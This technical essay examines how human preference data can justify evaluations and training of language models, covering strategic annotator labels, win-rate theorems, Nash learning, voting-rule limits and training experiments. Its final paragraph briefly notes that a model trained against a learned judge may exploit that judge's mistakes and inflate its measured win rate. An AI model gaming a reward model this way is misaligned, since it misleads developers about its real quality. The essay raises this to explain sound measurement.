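Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate with a mechanism they call *voting by issues*. It largely avoids the limits set by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each vote is between only two actions. They prove that it is strategyproof as long as an action's probability never falls when it gains a vote. Majority rule is one version. Random dictatorship is another, and they show that a single model can reproduce its average effects, so a developer doesn't need to train one model per person.

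They also prove that random dictatorship's worst-case loss of average utility has no limit. In the Pell Grant example, the method mentions the grant only 20% of the time and so achieves a fifth of the possible gain. The losses were limited in their tests on real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. But these tests measured how well each method serves people whose preferences are known, not whether people would lie.

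One of their results seems to contradict the burying example, but it covers only the reward-fitting stage of RLHF. They prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled, anonymous labels is strategyproof if the labels are noise-free and the deployed model faces the same pairs as the annotators. In this setting, the model uses the fitted reward to choose between two given responses, which on average has the same effect on people's utility as asking a random labeler to choose. An annotator who prefers B to C can therefore only lose by reporting the opposite.

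Annotators can gain from burying when a developer later trains a policy that can give any response, because a label on B and C then also affects how often the policy gives A. Language models can usually give a vast number of responses, so the burying example is probably closer to how developers use preference data.

### Has anyone seen it happen?

None of these papers documents annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a language model, though Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might do so to reinforce narratives they favor.

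We can learn little from this about how common misreporting is, because a deliberately false label looks the same as a mistake or an honest disagreement. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, so many false labels could go unnoticed.

Labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators who may put in little effort or lie. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, cite decades of research showing that people answer questions without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot. Paid contractors usually have little stake in how the model behaves, so most of them seem more likely to be careless than strategic. The motive to lie is stronger on political topics, or when a vendor has a commercial interest in the result.

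Developers who record which annotator gave each label could look for burying. In the medicine example, they could check whether people who prefer A report that C beats B much more often than everyone else does. This pattern wouldn't prove that those people were lying, since some people who like direct answers may sincerely think a cautious answer is worse than none. A stronger test would be to ask the same people to compare B with C again when they know that their answer won't affect any model.

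## Is win rate the only evaluation that preference data can justify?

Win rate ignores strength of preference, changes with the opponents and can reward lying. Developers might have to accept these faults if preference data couldn't justify any other evaluation. Zhang and Ranganath come close to arguing that it can't. They prove that win rate and its close variants are the only evaluations that meet two conditions, and they conclude that nothing else can matter to a developer who has only preference data. The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on one condition, linearity, and there are good reasons to reject that condition in some cases.

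### The two conditions and the proof

In this argument, an evaluation is a rule V that gives a policy a single number. V can depend on the prompts, the opponents and the preference probabilities. The developer chooses the prompts and opponents, and the annotators provide the preferences.

The first condition, *preference consistency*, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the policy always answers y and the opponent always answers y′. V must then equal h(P(y ≻ y′)), where h is a strictly increasing function that is the same for every prompt and pair of answers.

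The second condition, *prevalence consistency*, says that V is linear. If a policy acts like π₁ with probability a and like π₂ the rest of the time, then

V(π) = a · V(π₁) + (1 − a) · V(π₂).

The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

The proof uses the fact that any policy is a mixture of policies that each give a single response, and that prompts and opponents can be broken down in the same way. By linearity, V is a weighted sum of its values on cases with one prompt, one response and one opponent response. Preference consistency makes each of these values h(P(y ≻ y′)), so V must be their average over random prompts, responses and opponents. Conversely, every average of this form meets both conditions.

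In the missed-dose example, a policy that gives the direct answer (A) and the cautious answer (B) half the time each meets three equally likely opponents, which makes six cases:

V = [h(0.5) + h(0.6) + h(0.6) + h(0.4) + h(0.5) + h(1)] / 6.

If h is the identity, V is the ordinary win rate, 0.6.

### Which win rate?

The theorem does not specify h or the opponents, and the choice of either can change whether A or B scores higher. With uniform opponents, B scores higher when h is the identity, but A scores higher, by 0.308 to 0.175, when h(p) = tanh(5(p − 1/2)), which is also strictly increasing. Reducing the share of refusals among the opponents can also put A first.

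So the theorem doesn't settle whether the direct answer or the cautious one is better. A developer who wants the majority's choice to win and one who prefers the compromise can both find an evaluation that meets the conditions. The choice of evaluation stops mattering only under extra assumptions, such as the Bradley–Terry model with no KL penalty.

Requiring h to be the same everywhere is more restrictive, because the developer can't give extra weight to comparisons where a bad answer could injure someone, except by changing the mix of prompts.

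### Do the reasons for linearity support it?

Zhang and Ranganath defend each condition by describing what goes wrong without it. If an evaluation isn't preference-consistent, a model can score well while giving only responses that people dislike. If it isn't linear in the policy, they argue, it weights preferences by something other than how often the model gives each response. If it isn't linear in the prompts or the opponents, it doesn't reflect the prompts or opponents the developer chose.

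This is a sound objection to some common metrics. Ranking accuracy, for example, can depend entirely on responses the model would almost never give.

But the 5th percentile of the Borda scores of a model's responses isn't linear, and it still depends on how often the model actually gives each response, so it doesn't have the fault that Zhang and Ranganath describe. Their reasons show that an evaluation should use the model's actual distribution of responses. Linearity also requires averaging scores over that distribution, which needs a separate argument.

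Such an argument might come from expected utility theory, which imposes essentially the same condition on choices between lotteries. Philosophers and economists have disputed that condition for decades, largely because it rules out some kinds of caution about risk.

### What a linear evaluation can't value

If an evaluation is linear, the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so no mixture can score higher than its best part. Variety itself therefore adds nothing to the score. A model that tells every user the same excellent story scores as well as one that varies among a hundred equally good ones.

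An evaluation that is linear in the prompts cannot give extra weight to the prompts on which a model does worst. Suppose one model has a win rate of 70% on each of 99 prompts and 5% on the last, while another has 69% on all 100. The first model has the higher average, 69.35%, so it ranks higher even if the prompt it fails on is about an overdose.

Choosing an h such as the log can preserve some caution about risk. But h applies to one comparison at a time, so it can't express a rule like "no topic's win rate may fall below 40%".

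The KL penalty isn't linear either, so the objective developers usually train on fails the test as an evaluation. Zhang and Ranganath treat the penalty as protection against overfitting to estimated preferences, not as part of what makes a model good. Their position is consistent, but it implies that any diversity the penalty preserves has no value in itself.

### Worst-case win rate and the Nash objective

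Nash learning from human feedback drops the fixed opponents. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate,

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. In voting theory, the solution is called a *maximal lottery*.

Condorcet's cycle shows why no linear evaluation can reproduce the worst-case win rate. A policy that always gives the same one of the three responses loses two thirds of the time to the response that beats it, so its worst case is 1/3. An equal mixture of the three wins half the time against every opponent, so its worst case is 1/2. A linear evaluation would give the mixture the average of its parts, which is 1/3.

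In the missed-dose example, the worst-case win rates of A, B and the refusal are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, so the Nash policy always gives A.

Halpern and colleagues note that the game has a unique equilibrium when each of the two policies is penalized for its own KL divergence from π_ref. Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, so it is hard to argue that this evaluation ignores what people want.

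Zhang and Ranganath include Nash learning among the methods that optimize win rate, because each policy tries to beat the other. This is right for any given opponent, but the worst-case win rate and the win rate against a particular opponent can move in opposite directions. If a policy in the cycle switches from always giving x to the equal mixture, its worst-case win rate rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while its win rate against an opponent that always gives y falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Anyone who considers this switch an improvement is using an evaluation that the theorem excludes.

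Researchers have also proposed such evaluations for comparing finished models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) starts from a maximal lottery over models, a mixture that can change sharply when the annotator population shifts slightly. The paper therefore proposes a version that optimizes the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

### What the table of preferences can determine

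Even if win rate is the only evaluation that meets these conditions, it is not the only quantity that preference data can determine. With enough labels, comparisons determine the preference probability of every pair the developer samples. Preference data therefore support anything that can be calculated from those probabilities as well as they support win rate. Examples include the Condorcet winner, the number of majority wins and the worst-case win rate.

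Siththaranjan and colleagues ask which voting rules a developer can calculate from preference probabilities alone. Borda's rule and majority rule both qualify. Among rules that award points by rank, only those with equal steps between ranks qualify, namely Borda's rule and its rescalings.

Two populations show why the others fail:

| | Half of annotators rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
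| Population 1 | x, y, z | z, y, x |
| Population 2 | y, x, z | z, x, y |

Every preference probability is 1/2 in both populations, but nobody in population 1 ranks y first and nobody in population 2 ranks x first. A rule that counts first choices therefore needs information that the table of preference probabilities lacks. Borda has a real advantage here over other points rules, but only when μ is uniform, and it has no such advantage over methods based on majorities.

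### Why comparisons don't determine average utility

Average utility is the most natural rival to win rate, and preference probabilities don't determine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone:

| | Value of b to half of people | Value of b to the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

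If people choose without error, b wins half the time in both populations. A learning method that always produces the same ranking from the same data must be wrong about at least one of the populations, however many labels it gets.

Noisy choices reveal something about strength of preference, but not enough to determine the average advantage of one option over another. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations whose members each follow a personal Bradley–Terry model. In one, everyone values b about 0.69 more than a. In the other, half the people might value b 6.91 more than a, and the other half 0.69 less. In both populations, a wins a third of the time, but b's average advantage is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second. The construction can make the second advantage arbitrarily large without changing the data.

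Response b is better on average in both of those populations, but noisy choices can also hide which response is better on average. In the earlier case, a few people's strong preference for one response was exactly offset in the data by everyone else's weak preference against it.

This happens because the logistic function levels off for large utility gaps. If each person's chance of choosing b were 1/2 plus a constant times the utility gap, averaging over people would give 1/2 plus that constant times the average gap. Win rate would then rank responses by average utility. Gölz and colleagues point to a simpler voting model with the same property, in which people vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility, so the vote counts estimate total utility. Halpern and colleagues conclude that anonymous comparisons could reliably identify the response with the highest average utility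 only if choice probability were linear in the utility gap.

These results concern what a method can guarantee for every population. Procaccia and colleagues prove theirs for two responses and acknowledge earlier work showing that enough responses can make such mixtures identifiable. However, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, unless the data identify who gave each label, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person.

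This means that a developer who cares about average utility needs either stronger assumptions or different data, not that win rate is a good substitute.

### What richer data add

Collecting a second comparison from the same person can distinguish populations that look identical in the table. Among people in the ranking example who prefer x to y, everyone in population 1 also prefers y to z, but nobody in population 2 does.

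*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) develops this idea for people whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and so to maximize average utility. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer can pursue other goals, such as protecting the worst-off people.

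One comparison is enough, despite the impossibility results, because of an assumption that everyone's weight vector has the same length, so nobody cares more overall than anyone else. Suppose the feature differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often. Then the winner's features minus the loser's average out to a fixed multiple of a person's weights, and averaging over people gives the same multiple of the population's average weights. If some people cared 100 times as much as others, this calculation would still count everyone equally.

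Another option is to show annotators three responses and ask for the best. In the ranking example, nobody in population 1 would choose y and nobody in population 2 would choose x. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which utilities vary across people according to a multivariate normal distribution. Its correlations describe, for instance, whether people who like one cautious answer tend to like another. The paper proves that pairwise data can't determine these correlations. For example, if all the average utilities are equal, every preference probability is 1/2 whatever the correlations are.

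Best-of-three choices do determine them, because they reveal how common each full ranking is:

P(x ≻ y ≻ z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(y is the best of the three).

The right side counts everyone who ranks y above z, then removes those who also rank y above x. For three responses, the shares of the six possible rankings determine the averages and correlations of the normal distribution, except for its overall scale and any shift that affects all responses equally. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend this to any number of responses.

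These additions still show only how people order responses, unless an assumption such as normality links order to strength of preference. If people choose without error, even a full ranking from every annotator couldn't distinguish the mild and severe versions of the missed-dose example.

Response times might justify evaluations other than win rate, if annotators know about the danger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. The paper presents a consistent estimator of the population's average preference that works without knowing who gave each label, even when the threshold is unknown. The method assumes that everyone shares the same threshold. Real response times also depend on how long the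 texts are and how carefully someone reads, so a careful annotator could look like an indifferent one. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, but recording them would be cheap.

Asking the same annotator again and letting annotators abstain are two other cheap ways to help explain why people disagree. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous either-or labels can't distinguish lasting differences between people from forced choices that hide the lack of a clear preference. Repeated questions help detect lasting differences, and abstentions show how often annotators would rather not choose. A developer needs both to separate the two explanations fully.

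### Training directly for win rate

Even if win rate were the only valid evaluation, it might not be the best thing to train on. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8b on HH-RLHF and on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each dataset, they trained a judge model, relabeled all the comparisons with it and later used it to measure win rate. This made the judge's preferences the true ones by definition, and the researchers could train on them without estimation error.

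They used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to maximize h-win rate against the starting model and varied three things:

- the function h (identity, log or logit)
- the penalty weight τ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1)
- the source of the preference probabilities (the judge itself, a Bradley–Terry reward model, or a second judge that made some mistakes)

This gives 36 settings per dataset. The table averages the measured win rates over the 12 combinations of penalty and source for each function.

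| Function h | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 62% | 57% |
| Logit | 57% | 56% |
| Log | 46% | 60% |

No function was consistently best. The identity had the highest win rate in 10 of the 24 head-to-head comparisons, the logit in nine and the log in five. Training on the true preferences, which are those of the judge itself, gave an average win rate of 54%, compared with 58% for each of the two imperfect sources.

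In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to its starting model more often than it won. One of these used the identity, the true preferences and τ = 1 on HH-RLHF, and ended with a win rate of 45%. The objective can't be at fault, because the starting model gets 50% against itself and incurs no penalty, so it scores higher on the objective than the trained model does.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimization matters more than the choice of objective. Across all settings, lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p = 0.00008). They found no significant effect of the penalty weight (p = 0.13), the source of preferences (p = 0.97) or the function (p between 0.54 and 0.87 for each pair).

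The conclusion about h is probably too strong, because those tests pool the two datasets. The identity beat the log in 11 of 12 settings on HH-RLHF, but in only three on OpenAssistant. Which function works better may well depend on the dataset. Developers also can't choose in advance what training loss a run will reach. But the failed runs are convincing evidence that optimization was a serious problem.

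### A simpler method with a lower ceiling

The experiments also included supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which trains the model to imitate the winner of each comparison. If both responses come from μ, the ideal result of this training gives y with probability 2μ(y)S(y), like the strategyproof lottery that returns the winner of a random comparison. Its win rate against μ is therefore

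Σ_y 2μ(y)S(y)² = 1/2 + 2 · Var_{y∼μ}[S(y)],

since S averages 1/2 under μ. The improvement depends entirely on how much the Borda scores of the original responses vary. Stricter filters, which keep only responses that do especially well, can increase it.

On OpenAssistant, supervised fine-tuning achieved about the win rate that the theory predicts. DPO did too when the penalty was strong, but fell short when it was weak. RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rate, and replacing its reward model with the true preferences made the result worse. In Zhang and Ranganath's summary, RLHF is best in theory, followed by DPO and then supervised fine-tuning, but the order reverses for ease of optimization.

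### Using win rate as a measure

A theorem about evaluation doesn't determine how to train a model, so a developer can accept win rate as the measure of success and still train with DPO or supervised fine-tuning if these produce a higher measured win rate. Zhang and Ranganath suggest combining methods, running several random seeds when training directly for win rate, and collecting comparisons between more varied responses.

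Direct training may also have become easier since their experiments, which used a small model and one standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *ArenaRL*'s travel-planning experiments, rewarding a model based on comparisons between its own attempts doubled its win rate against stronger models' answers.

Measuring win rate avoids these optimization problems. It requires only sampled responses, chosen opponents and a judge, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often that judge prefers the model. But when the judge is a learned preference model that also supplied the training signal, the trained model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The measured win rate is likely to be too high in that case, so a developer who trains for win rate should measure it with people or a separate judge.
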